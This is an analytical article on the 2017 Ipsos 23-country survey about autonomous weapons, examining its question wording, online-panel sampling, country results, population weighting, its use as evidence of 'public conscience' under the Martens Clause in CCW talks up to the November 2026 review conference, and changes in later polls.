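# The 2017 Ipsos poll on autonomous weapons in 23 countries

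## What Ipsos asked, whom it asked and who commissioned it

In January 2017 the market research company Ipsos asked members of its online panels in 23 countries how they felt about using autonomous weapons in war. On average across the countries, 56% opposed it, 24% supported it and 19% were not sure (the figures don't add up to 100% because of rounding). Ipsos published the result that February in a press release headed *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. Groups that wanted to ban such weapons soon cited it, as did the Red Cross. The reliability of the figure depends on the wording of one survey question and on who answered it.

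### The weapons, the talks and the campaigners

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the laws of war, uses a similar working definition in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). A person launches the weapon or switches it on, and its sensors and software then determine what it strikes and when, whereas a human operator picks the target for a remotely piloted drone. By this definition a few autonomous weapons already exist, including systems that protect ships and bases by shooting down incoming missiles and mortar rounds, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. Campaigners usually mean something more advanced, and Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "have not yet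 been developed". The two accounts are compatible because governments had not agreed on a definition.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its member states held informal expert meetings on the subject in 2014, 2015 and 2016. On 16 December 2016, a few weeks before the poll, the treaty's 123 parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to any interested state, in the *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The group was to meet for ten days in 2017 and write a report, but it had no instruction to negotiate a treaty. The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Russia argued for much of 2016 that a formal group was premature and gave way only at the conference, according to the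 Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016*. By then 19 states wanted a ban. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years elaborating an international instrument, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch co-founded it in 2012 and still coordinated it when Ipsos ran the poll. At a preparatory meeting for the 2016 conference, Human Rights Watch (2016) asked CCW governments to ban these weapons pre-emptively, ideally through a sixth protocol to the convention. The coalition had 75 member organisations by August 2018.

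### The question

Ipsos put a short introduction before its question. Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the Campaign, reproduced the full text in *New poll indicates that 55% of Canadians oppose autonomous weapons systems* in the week of the release.

Respondents first read that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of autonomous weapons. This is a fair simplification, since the CCW's member states conducted the review at meetings in the UN's Geneva offices. Respondents therefore saw the word "moral" before they learned what the weapons were.

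Ipsos then described the systems as "capable of independently selecting targets" and of attacking them without human intervention, which is very close to the ICRC's wording. The description used the present tense, as if such weapons were already in service, and did not specify the kind of target. It could apply to a gun that shoots down missiles or a machine that hunts soldiers. The difference matters because the ICRC finds the ethical concerns most acute when a weapon targets people directly, and nobody can tell from the answers which kind of weapon a respondent had in mind.

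Ipsos then contrasted the systems with "current day 'drones'", for which humans select and attack the targets. Many respondents had probably heard of armed drones but no other military robots, so the contrast helped prevent them from confusing the two. It also made the absence of a human the only feature by which to judge the weapons. Ipsos gave no arguments for them, such as greater precision or less danger to a country's own troops, or against them, such as the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a wrongful killing.

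Last came the question itself: how did respondents feel about the use of autonomous weapons "in war"? They could choose among five answers:

- strongly support
- somewhat support
- somewhat oppose
- strongly oppose
- not sure

The headline figure of 56% opposed combines the two "oppose" answers, so it includes both firm objectors and people who only leaned towards opposition. The 24% in support likewise combines the two "support" answers. Two years later, Ipsos and Human Rights Watch both described this 24% as "not opposed", which is weaker than the answers these people had picked.

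Ipsos wrote "autonomous weapons" throughout, without "lethal" or "fully", and did not use the campaigners' phrase "killer robots" in the question. Human Rights Watch, in a report of August 2018, treated the term as equivalent to "fully autonomous weapons", which seems reasonable given the definition that respondents had just read. The omission of "lethal" is harder to dismiss, for the reason already given about targets. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives a text containing "lethal" as the one Ipsos used in all three of its surveys on the subject, in 2017, 2018 and 2020. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the text that Mines Action Canada printed in 2017 does not contain the word, and Human Rights Watch noted that the question was slightly revised for the 2018 survey.

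Ipsos asked about the use of autonomous weapons in war. It did not ask separately about developing them, or about a ban or treaty. The 56% who opposed their use could therefore include people who want their own army to keep some in reserve, or who doubt that a treaty would restrain anybody.

### The sample

Ipsos asked the question in its monthly online survey, then spelled Global @dvisor. Respondents came from the Ipsos Online Panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. They were aged 18 to 64 in the United States and Canada and 16 to 64 elsewhere. If anything, leaving out people aged 65 and over probably raised the measured support a little, since support was lower among respondents over 50 than among those under 35.

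Ipsos reported interviews with 11,500 adults in its press release, and most later accounts repeat that number. However, the topline, the table of results that Ipsos published with the release, lists 17,581 people interviewed. Ipsos had aimed for about 1,000 people in each of 12 countries and about 500 in each of the others, and then weighted every country to 500. The 11,500 is the weighted total for all 23 countries.

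The headline figure of 56% opposed is an average across countries, weighted so that each country counts equally whatever its population. Ipsos interviewed roughly twice as many people in India as in Sweden, so each Indian respondent's answer counted about half as much as a Swedish respondent's. The 56% is therefore not an estimate of the share of people opposed in the 23 countries' combined population, or in the world.

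Sources also disagree about the number of countries. Ipsos wrote in the release that it ran the monthly survey in 25 countries, but it listed only 24 in the results it was reporting. Its note on sample sizes also mentions Israel and Malta, which are not among the 24; this appears to be standard text left in by mistake. The Saudi Arabia column in the topline is empty, which leaves 23 countries with results. The ICRC and the August 2018 report by Human Rights Watch both repeated the figure of 25. Mines Action Canada also wrote 25 but listed 24 in a footnote. Human Rights Watch had corrected the number to 23 by the time of the 2018 survey, and a calculation from the weighted sample confirms that figure.

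Ipsos stated the precision of its results as a credibility interval of ±3.5 points where it interviewed 1,000 people and ±5.0 points where it interviewed 500. Pollsters normally quote a margin of error, which requires every member of the population to have a known chance of selection, a condition that an online panel does not meet. To calculate a credibility interval, the pollster uses a statistical model that combines an initial assumption about the likely share with the answers received to give a range in which the true share probably lies. The interval's accuracy depends on the assumption that panel members resemble the rest of the population once the data have been weighted. Ipsos's intervals are slightly wider than the textbook margins of error for random samples of the same size, which are about 3.1 and 4.4 points.

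A gap between two countries with samples of 500 means little unless it is at least about seven points. The average across all 23 countries is much more precise. If the samples are independent of one another, its interval is roughly ±0.9 points, so chance alone could not have turned a minority into that 56%. These figures may understate the uncertainty, because Ipsos published no intervals adjusted for the effect of weighting in 2017. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) did include adjusted intervals for the 2018 survey, which were ±5.0 points for 1,000 people and ±6.5 for 500.

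The more serious doubt is whether people who join an online panel are representative of their country. In the same 2019 release, Ipsos warned that its samples in countries with lower internet use "should not be considered fully nationally representative" and instead represented a more affluent, connected population. Eight of the countries it listed were in the 2017 poll.

| How Ipsos described the country's sample in 2019 | About 1,000 interviews in 2017 (±3.5 points) | About 500 interviews in 2017 (±5.0 points) |
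|---|---|---|
| Representative of the national population in the ages covered | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Japan, Spain, United States | Argentina, Belgium, Hungary, Poland, South Korea, Sweden |
| More affluent and connected than the population | Brazil, China, India | Mexico, Peru, Russia, South Africa, Turkey |

Ipsos put no such warning in the 2017 release. The warning should apply at least as strongly to that poll, because internet access in these countries was probably no wider two years earlier. The eight make up over a third of the countries in the average and include the most favourable country, India, and the two most opposed, Russia and Peru. The direction of the bias is unknown, because Ipsos had no data on the people its panel missed. Richer and better-connected Indians, for example, may favour autonomous weapons more or less than other Indians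 do.

### The dates and the sponsor

Ipsos and Human Rights Watch both date the survey to January 2017. The ICRC dates the press release to 7 February 2017, which fits Ipsos' own list of its polls, where the release appears directly above one dated 1 February.

It is less clear who paid for the 2017 poll. Ipsos named no client in its release, although it did name clients elsewhere at the time. For example, Ipsos' *Core Political Data* (2017), a survey of 3,151 Americans in the last days of January 2017, is labelled as a poll for Reuters. The Campaign did commission the two later polls. Ipsos stated that it had carried out the 2018 survey on behalf of Human Rights Watch for the Campaign, and Human Rights Watch (2021) described the 2020 survey as a Campaign commission too. The Campaign now presents the three polls as a series, but this does not establish that it commissioned the first.

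The campaigners' own accounts also suggest that the Campaign did not commission the 2017 poll. Mines Action Canada had good reason to mention such a commission when it wrote about the survey in the week of the release, but it credited Ipsos alone. When Human Rights Watch announced the 2018 results, it called that survey the Campaign's and said only that the earlier one was by "the same company". The Campaign drew the same distinction in *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*.

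No public statement of who paid for the 2017 question has been found. Ipsos may have added it to the monthly survey without a client, or for one that preferred not to be named. The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the Campaign had no part in it. Calling the 2017 survey a Campaign poll assumes that the later arrangement was already in place.

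## How the 23 countries answered

Majorities opposed the use of autonomous weapons in 18 of the 23 countries. In Poland, France and the United States, opponents outnumbered supporters but made up less than half of respondents. Supporters led only in China and India. The table shows the four countries with the most opposition and the three with the most support, sorted by opposition.

| Country | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Opposed, among those with an opinion | Credibility interval |
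|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 16% | 69% | 16% | 81% | ±5.0 |
| Peru | 26% | 67% | 7% | 72% | ±5.0 |
| Spain | 15% | 66% | 19% | 81% | ±3.5 |
| Argentina | 17% | 66% | 17% | 80% | ±5.0 |
| United States | 34% | 45% | 21% | 57% | ±3.5 |
| China | 47% | 36% | 17% | 43% | ±3.5 |
| India | 60% | 31% | 10% | 34% | ±3.5 |
| *Average of all 23* | *24%* | *56%* | *19%* | *70%* | |

The first three columns of figures are Ipsos' own. The fourth is calculated from them by leaving out the people who were not sure.

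The other 14 countries with a majority against were Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Germany, Great Britain, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden and Turkey. Region explains little of the variation in opposition. Two-thirds of respondents in Peru and Argentina were opposed, while Brazil, which borders both, only just reached half. Opposition was very high in Spain but fell short of a majority in neighboring France.

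Ipsos did not ask people for their reasons, so explaining the Indian and Chinese results requires other evidence. One possibility is that people judge these weapons partly by what they think of AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States but not India. The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of military force. A country with many AI enthusiasts would then show more support, even if its people reasoned the same way as people elsewhere. However, this is a correlation from a January 2026 survey that covered a range of military uses. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries, including China.

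Optimism may also partly explain the Indian and Chinese answers, but it can't fully explain them. In Ipsos' *The Economic Pulse of the World* (2017), a wave of the same monthly survey from that spring, about eight in ten respondents in both countries called their national economy good, the highest shares of any country. But nearly as many Germans said the same about their own economy, and most Germans opposed autonomous weapons.

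The Chinese result has some outside support. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which Chinese respondents were again the most favourable.

### Uncertainty and strength of feeling

The share of people who were not sure ranged from 7% in Peru to 31% in Japan and 32% in France, so a ranking by opposition alone is misleading. Ipsos put Peru second on its "list of least supportive countries", but 26% of Peruvians supported the weapons, slightly more than the average of 24%. Peru ranks so high because very few people there were unsure.

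In Japan, by contrast, opponents were only just a majority of all respondents, but nearly a third had no view. Among those who did, more than seven in ten were opposed, a share at least as high as in Peru. In France, opponents would have needed about 74% of the people with an opinion to reach half of the whole sample, so the lack of a French majority reflects indecision as much as support.

Undecided respondents could have changed which side led in four countries: Poland, France, the United States and China. Americans, for example, opposed the weapons by 11 points, with 21% undecided. The undecided could not have changed the result in India, where supporters led by 29 points and only 10% were undecided.

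"Not sure" could mean indifference, mixed feelings or unfamiliarity with the subject, and unfamiliarity is probably a large part of it. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people in France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–2023. The survey found widespread uncertainty and little knowledge of the technology, but respondents leaned towards a negative view of it and mostly wanted regulation. If the same was true in 2017, many of the undecided might have leaned towards opposition when pressed, but this is a guess based on a survey taken six years later.

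The combined "oppose" figure also doesn't show how strongly people felt. In Argentina 53% of respondents were strongly opposed, compared with 15% in India. The "somewhat oppose" shares were close, at about 13% and 16%, so nearly all of the difference in opposition between the two countries comes from people who were strongly opposed. They made up four in five opponents in Argentina and about half in India.

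### Which differences exceed sampling error

The credibility intervals, ±3.5 points for the larger samples and ±5.0 for the smaller, match the table in Ipsos' *Credibility Intervals for Online Polling*, a note from 2012 that explains the method. The initial assumption is that every level of opposition, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. Ipsos reports the widest interval that a sample of a given size can produce, which occurs when opinion is split evenly. For a sample of *n* people this is approximately:

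1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*) × √1.3

The first two terms give the standard margin of error at 95% confidence. The last term widens it by 14% as a standard allowance for weighting, and is the same for every country no matter how heavily Ipsos weighted the sample. But in the spring 2017 wave, Ipsos quoted ±3.1 and ±4.5 points for the same sample sizes, roughly what the formula gives without the allowance. The wider figures are safer to use.

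A comparison of two countries has to take account of the error in both. The usual method is to square the two intervals, add them and take the square root. The gap that chance could plausibly produce is then:

- about 7.1 points between two countries with 500 interviews each
- about 6.1 points between one with 500 and one with 1,000
- about 4.9 points between two with 1,000 each

Russia's leads over Peru (two points) and Argentina (three points) are well inside the first of these limits, and its lead over Spain is inside the second. Any of the four could have been the most opposed, so the data don't justify a headline that singles out Russia. The 38-point gap between Russia and India is more than six times the limit. The United States also differs clearly from both ends of the table, with opposition 24 points lower than in Russia and 9 points higher than in China. The five-point difference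 in opposition between India and China is right at the limit, although India's 13-point lead in support is clear.

The intervals also make the count of 18 majorities uncertain. In Brazil and Japan, opposition was less than 3.5 points above half, so the true figure may have been slightly below half. Support in China was 47% in the sample, but it may have been a majority among the people the panel represents. The poll is more reliable on which side was larger. In both China and the United States, the larger side led by 11 points in a sample of 1,000, which is more than the roughly six points that chance could explain.

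### Men, women and age groups

Across all the countries, 29% of men supported the weapons, compared with 20% of women. Support was also 29% among people under 35, but 18% among those aged 50 to 64. Each group contains thousands of respondents, so sampling error can't account for either gap.

The difference between the sexes was much larger in the United States, where 45% of men were in favour but only 23% of women. American women were close to the 20% average for women, while American men were 16 points above the average for men, so the country's place among the three most supportive is mostly due to its men. The 22-point gap is about three times what chance could produce with roughly 500 respondents of each sex.

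Among Americans, 41% of those under 35 were in favour, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64. Ipsos also described the age difference as "even more significant in the US", but the gap was 13 points there and 11 points across all the countries. If each age group made up about a third of the American sample, the margin of error on the American gap is more than eight points either way. Younger Americans were more supportive than older ones, but there is no good reason to think that age mattered more in the US than elsewhere.

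All these figures measure support only. The 80% of women who did not support the weapons included some who were unsure as well as some who were opposed.

### What the 56% averages

The headline figure gives each country equal weight. The calculations below, which Ipsos did not make, use its country results to show how much that choice affects the figure.

Across the 23 countries, opposition averaged 56% and support averaged 24%. Without India, where 31% were opposed, and China, where 36% were, average opposition rises to 58.5% and average support falls to 21.5%. The change is small because each country counts equally, so the two together have only about 9% of the weight.

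Weighting by population changes this completely. Mid-2017 estimates from the United Nations put India at 1,339 million people and China at 1,410 million, out of 4,397 million in the 23 countries together. The two now carry 62.5% of the weight. Suppose that each country's whole population divided in the same way as its panel:

| Millions of people | India | China | Other 21 countries | Total | Share of 4,397 million |
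|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 804 | 662 | 394 | 1,860 | 42.3% |
| Oppose | 415 | 507 | 916 | 1,838 | 41.8% |

When the countries are weighted by population, the opponents' 32-point lead becomes a tie. India and China offset the other 21 countries, where opponents lead by more than two to one. The 56% figure therefore does not show that most people in these countries oppose autonomous weapons.

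The poll also does not show that world opinion was evenly divided. The tie depends mostly on about 1,000 online respondents in India and a similar number in China, who were 11% of those interviewed but account for nearly two-thirds of the weighted result. Sampling error alone is about ±1.6 points for each of the weighted shares, support and opposition, so the half-point lead for supporters is too small to show which side was larger.

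The larger problem is that the panels in both countries were not nationally representative, as Ipsos was already warning in spring 2017. Pew Research Center's *Social Media Use Continues to Rise in Developing Countries* reports that only one in four Indians used the internet or owned a smartphone in 2017. Even if the Indian panel had represented that group perfectly, its 60% support would amount to 15% of the country, and the views of the other three-quarters would be unknown.

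AAPOR's *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012), a statement by the American pollsters' association, warns that weighting volunteer panels by known characteristics may not be enough to correct this problem. The risk looks especially high here because people who spend time online may well think differently about machines from people who have never used the internet.

Errors in the figures for India and China would have a large effect on the weighted result. If the Indian figure for support were 10 points too high, the weighted figure would be 3 points too high. China has just as much influence. In December 2018, Ipsos found 32% of Chinese respondents in favour and 60% opposed. Using those figures for China and leaving the other countries unchanged would move the weighted result to about 37.5% in favour and 49.5% against, but would move the country average by only about one point.

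Both averages also leave out most of the world's countries. South Africa was the only African country with results. The survey did not include Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Bangladesh, four of the eight most populous countries in 2017. Together they had more than 800 million people, by United Nations estimates.

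## Whether the poll shows a public conscience against these weapons

Opinion polls, which lawyers do not normally use to decide whether a weapon is legal, entered this debate because of the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war. When no treaty covers a case, the clause still protects civilians and combatants under principles that derive from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners argue that widespread moral objection to them carries legal weight.

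### The Martens Clause

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the Martens Clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to end a deadlock over military occupation. The great powers wanted a treaty on what an occupying army could do, but smaller states feared it would give their people too little protection. The clause allowed people who resisted an occupier to claim at least the protection of general principles where the treaty had no rule. Human Rights Watch tells this history in *Heed the Call*, a report it published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in August 2018. Most treaties since 1925 that prohibit weapons include some form of the clause, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has it in its preamble.

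Lawyers disagree about the force of the Martens Clause, and the legal value of a poll depends on who is right. On the narrow reading, which powerful states tend to prefer, the clause is a reminder that customary law still applies when no treaty covers a case. Custom comes from what states do and believe the law requires, so a survey of the public is irrelevant. On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are independent legal standards. A weapon that violates either one is already unlawful, and good evidence of the public conscience could decide whether a weapon is lawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, arguing that lawyers should interpret a rule in line with humanity and conscience when its meaning is in doubt.

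Human Rights Watch objects to the narrow reading because it makes two of the clause's three terms redundant. The ICRC leaves the legal dispute open, but points out that ideas of humanity and public conscience have led governments to negotiate treaties on particular weapons. The usual precedent is the CCW's 1995 protocol, which pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. Supporters of that ban called the lasers abhorrent to "the conscience of humanity", and the ICRC circulated photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch's account of the campaign mentions no opinion polls, so governments can apparently act on an appeal to public conscience that nobody has measured.

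### How the poll reached the UN talks

Researchers had presented polls on autonomous weapons in Geneva before Ipsos conducted its own. The political scientist Charli Carpenter presented an American survey at a side event during the first CCW expert meeting in 2014, as she explained on the website Good Authority. A year later a research group presented an international poll to the CCW, according to Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to the United Nations CCW*.

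Within days of the poll's release in February 2017, Mines Action Canada publicised the finding that 55% of Canadians were opposed, including 34% who were strongly opposed. Its director, Paul Hannon, said it was time for the government to "catch up to the citizens" and adopt a national policy. The group also asked for the public and parliament to be involved in drafting Canada's position before that year's UN talks. The data can support this modest request, since opponents were a majority even at the bottom of the credibility interval and only about 20% of Canadians were in favour. Hannon also said the survey confirmed that most Canadians want "meaningful human control" over weapons at all times, but Ipsos had not asked about that.

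The ICRC published its ethics paper on 3 April 2018, six days before a meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, and submitted it to the Group. The Campaign could not do the same because the CCW does not accept working papers from NGOs, as the Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham (2018), noted in *Report on Activities*, her account of that meeting. The ICRC gave the poll's average result and both ends of the country ranking, so delegates who read the paper could see how far India and China differed from the rest. It called polls a "potential marker of the public conscience" but warned that public opinion "does not necessarily equal public conscience", citing an essay by the philosopher Robert Sparrow.

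At the April meeting, Human Rights Watch (2018) asked governments to keep people's "basic revulsion" in mind during the technical discussions and to take the Martens Clause into account. *Heed the Call*, which came out shortly before the Group met again on 27 August, set out the evidence for that revulsion at length. The Ipsos poll was the largest of the four surveys it described. Human Rights Watch conceded that polls alone "are not sufficient measures of the public conscience", partly because answers depend on the question and need not involve any moral thought. It still concluded that the public conscience shows widespread support for a ban. The Ipsos poll can't support that conclusion, because its question did not mention a ban. A Belgian poll in the same report is better evidence, since 60% of respondents wanted their country to support international efforts to ban the weapons.

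In November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told the CCW about a new and more suitable poll of its own, in which three-quarters of respondents in ten European countries wanted their governments to work towards a ban. Six years later, Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS 12 May* (2025) still invoked the Martens Clause and called the dictates of the public conscience "clear".

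No government appears to have cited the Ipsos poll in a CCW statement or working paper, although the record is long and a citation may have gone unnoticed. Governments did appeal to public conscience. In April 2018, for example, the African Group called it "against public conscience" for humans to give up control to machines. In the passage Human Rights Watch quotes, the group presents this as its own moral judgement and does not mention surveys.

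### The case for the poll as evidence

Human Rights Watch bases its case on more than polls. Following the jurist Theodor Meron, it looks for the public conscience in the opinions of governments and the public, and it counts expert views as part of public opinion. The Ipsos poll found majorities against the weapons in most of the countries surveyed, and smaller surveys had similar results. By June 2018, more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a call for a ban, and over 160 religious leaders had signed a separate declaration calling for one. Twenty-six governments also supported a ban.

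The poll and the open letters make a stronger argument together than either does alone. People who sign an open letter have usually thought about the subject, but they are a self-selected group. Ipsos did not choose its respondents for their views on weapons, though they may have given the subject little thought. When both groups lean the same way, it is harder to attribute the result to ignorance or activism.

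However, the sources that agree are less independent than they look. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which organised one of the expert statements, co-founded the Campaign, and two of the organisations behind a letter from Nobel peace laureates sat on its steering committee. Organisations can also quote the surveys selectively. Human Rights Watch reported that 56% of respondents to the Open Roboethics poll opposed developing and using the weapons, while the ICRC reported from the same poll that 67% wanted every type banned.

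Opponents of a ban argued at the 2014 meeting that public opinion was fickle and easy to manipulate, and might reflect self-interest or fears stoked by hype. Carpenter replied that researchers could test whether opposition comes from conscience. In a survey by the polling company YouGov, 1,000 Americans rated their support for autonomous weapons on a five-point scale and then explained their answers in their own words, so researchers could code and count the reasons.

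Most opponents gave moral or humanitarian reasons. "Humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians" were three of the four most common labels for their comments, and very few people mentioned a robot uprising. Supporters wrote mainly about protecting American troops and national security. People with more education and people with more interest in public affairs were more likely to oppose the weapons, which counts against the idea that people objected only because they knew too little.

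This is good evidence that the kind of opposition Ipsos measured can express a moral judgement. But it comes from one country, and Ipsos didn't ask for reasons, so nobody knows whether opponents in Russia or Peru thought the same way. Carpenter's division between moral and self-interested reasons is also open to dispute. She treats protecting one's own troops as self-interest, but the ICRC lists a military's duty to protect its forces among the ethical arguments for these weapons. People who would rather send a machine into battle than a conscript may also be acting on conscience.

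### The case against

Sparrow made the most careful objection in an essay that the ICRC (2017) published on its law blog but did not adopt as policy. He distinguishes "the conscience of the public", which is the sum of what individuals happen to think, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after an open debate in which they have to give one another reasons. Sparrow argues that having to persuade others moves people away from their narrow interests and towards the common good, and that this gives the conclusion its moral authority. The Ipsos survey did not require respondents to reflect on the subject, though they may have done so before.

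Sparrow helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and has argued elsewhere that using autonomous weapons would violate the human rights of combatants. So his doubts about polls can't be dismissed as an attempt to protect a military programme.

He also doubts that anyone can poll the relevant public, which is the whole world. This is a serious problem for the Ipsos figure, because opponents no longer lead when the 23 countries are weighted by population. The poll does not establish a public conscience against these weapons if that means the view of most people alive. The 18 national majorities are much stronger evidence if it means a judgement that recurs across many different societies. Human Rights Watch's definition is closer to the second meaning, since "public" there covers the concerns of a range of people and institutions.

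Sparrow also objects that respondents know too little about weapons that were mostly hypothetical, and that opinion can shift quickly, so a law that followed the polls would have no settled content. He is almost as wary of relying on experts, who often come from the countries developing the weapons and have close ties to their armed forces. He favors an inclusive debate at many levels of society and in many countries, but does not claim that such a debate has settled the question. A poll could still contribute by informing negotiators about the views of people outside the negotiations. The ICRC similarly writes that polls can "spark debate" and reveal trends.

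Respondents may also have had different weapons in mind. In its April 2015 statement, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the U.S. Delegation argued that the ethical questions must concern a particular weapon, for a particular use, in a particular context. Ipsos' question does not meet that standard because it covered the whole category.

The American legal objection would apply even if the poll were perfect. The delegation said the Martens Clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular ...". On this view, a weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it, and governments that could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is could hardly have banned it by custom. This narrow reading of the clause contradicts the claim in *Heed the Call* that fully autonomous weapons would violate it.

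Yet the delegation also accepted that humanity and public conscience were "relevant and important" to the moral discussion, and might in time indicate emerging norms. On that view, the poll could support an argument for a new treaty, which Human Rights Watch was asking governments to negotiate, but it is much less useful for showing that the weapons are already illegal. Even as moral evidence, the result is ambiguous, because either a considered public conscience against the weapons or a general distrust of unfamiliar machines would produce majorities like these.

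### Publics and their governments

If public opposition influenced governments, those whose publics opposed the weapons should have been more supportive of a treaty. Wareham listed which governments did and did not want to negotiate new international law on these weapons in May 2018. The table groups the 23 polled countries by her lists and by whether a majority of respondents in each country were opposed.

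| Government's position on new law, May 2018 | Majority of sample opposed | No majority opposed |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Peru, South Africa | China |
| Against | Australia, Belgium, Germany, Great Britain, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey | France, United States |
| On neither list | Canada, Hungary, Italy, Japan | India, Poland |

A majority of the sample opposed the weapons in five of the six countries whose governments favoured new law, and in nine of the eleven whose governments rejected it. These proportions are almost identical, at 83% and 82%. They show no sign of a link between the poll results and government positions, though a weak one could be missed with so few countries. China's sample was among the most favourable to the weapons, yet its government called for a ban on their use, but not on their development or production.

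These governments were not necessarily defying their publics, since a person can oppose the use of these weapons and still trust existing law to limit that use. Nearly every state that spoke in April 2018 also agreed that humans must keep control over the use of force, but they disagreed about whether that required a treaty.

Belgium offers the best hint that a poll might influence policy. Its government opposed new law in May 2018. The Belgian poll on a ban came out on 3 July, and that month parliament passed a resolution asking the government to support international efforts to ban the weapons' use. But 116 Belgian scientists had called for a ban in December 2017, so the poll was at most one influence among several.

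Russia shows the clearest mismatch between public opinion and government policy. Its sample was among the most opposed to these weapons, but at the April 2018 meeting its government joined those of France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States in explicitly rejecting any move to negotiate new law.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Human Rights Watch had wanted the CCW to agree a negotiating mandate in November 2018 and finish a treaty by the end of 2019. Eight years later governments were still arguing about the mandate, though support for a treaty was broad. Halfway through the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The rise from the 32 governments Wareham listed in 2018 is smaller than it looks, because her list left out states that had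 backed a treaty only through a group statement. Human Rights Watch included those states and already counted more than 100.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News described in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Magnus Løvold (2026), is the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and he relied partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings.

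According to Løvold, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Over the following days, supporters repeatedly weakened the text to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on the Saturday, the draft contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

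The CCW's 128 parties adopted that version on 21 November. In an AFP report published by The New Indian Express, conference president Julien Thoni confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected it to become clear over the next two years which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which governments could regulate. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding, and under the consensus rule Russia or any other member can still keep it from being binding.

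## Whether the result holds when the question or the year changes

In January 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published a second Ipsos poll, in which 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, up from 56% in 2017. The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, said in a Human Rights Watch press release that public sentiment was "hardening". But Ipsos had changed the question, which makes it hard to tell whether opinion had moved.

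### The rise from 56% to 61%

Ipsos interviewed 18,795 people in 26 countries between 26 November and 7 December 2018. Adding Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, which were not in the 2017 poll, did not raise the average. In 2018, opposition averaged 61.0% across the 23 countries that were also in the 2017 poll (1,403 ÷ 23) and 61.0% across all 26 (1,585 ÷ 26).

Sampling error doesn't explain the rise either. The two 23-country averages differed by about five points. Each has an interval of about ±0.9 points, so they could differ by up to 1.3 points by chance. With the wider intervals that Ipsos calculated in 2018 to allow for weighting, those figures are ±1.2 and 1.7.

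The change varied widely across countries. The table shows the percentage opposed in some of them, including results from a third poll, which Ipsos began in November 2020.

| Country | January 2017 | Late 2018 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 60% | 53% |
| Turkey | 57% | 78% | 73% |
| France | 46% | 59% | 47% |
| United States | 45% | 52% | 55% |
| India | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| Brazil | 52% | 46% | 62% |
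| Russia | 69% | 59% | 58% |
| *Average of the same 23 countries* | *56%* | *61%* | *61%* |

Opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, which together account for nearly two points of the five-point rise in the average. In the other 21 countries it rose by about three points on average. With the wider intervals, a change in one country is clear only if it exceeds about seven points where Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people each time, or about nine where it interviewed 500. By that standard, opposition clearly rose in six countries (China, Turkey, France, Hungary, Poland and South Korea) and clearly fell in Russia. The changes in the other 16 are too small to interpret individually.

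### What else had changed

In 2017 Ipsos asked about "autonomous weapons" and described them as already capable of selecting targets. In 2018 it asked about "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and wrote that they "would be capable" of doing so. Human Rights Watch disclosed the change in wording but still called the two surveys "near-identical".

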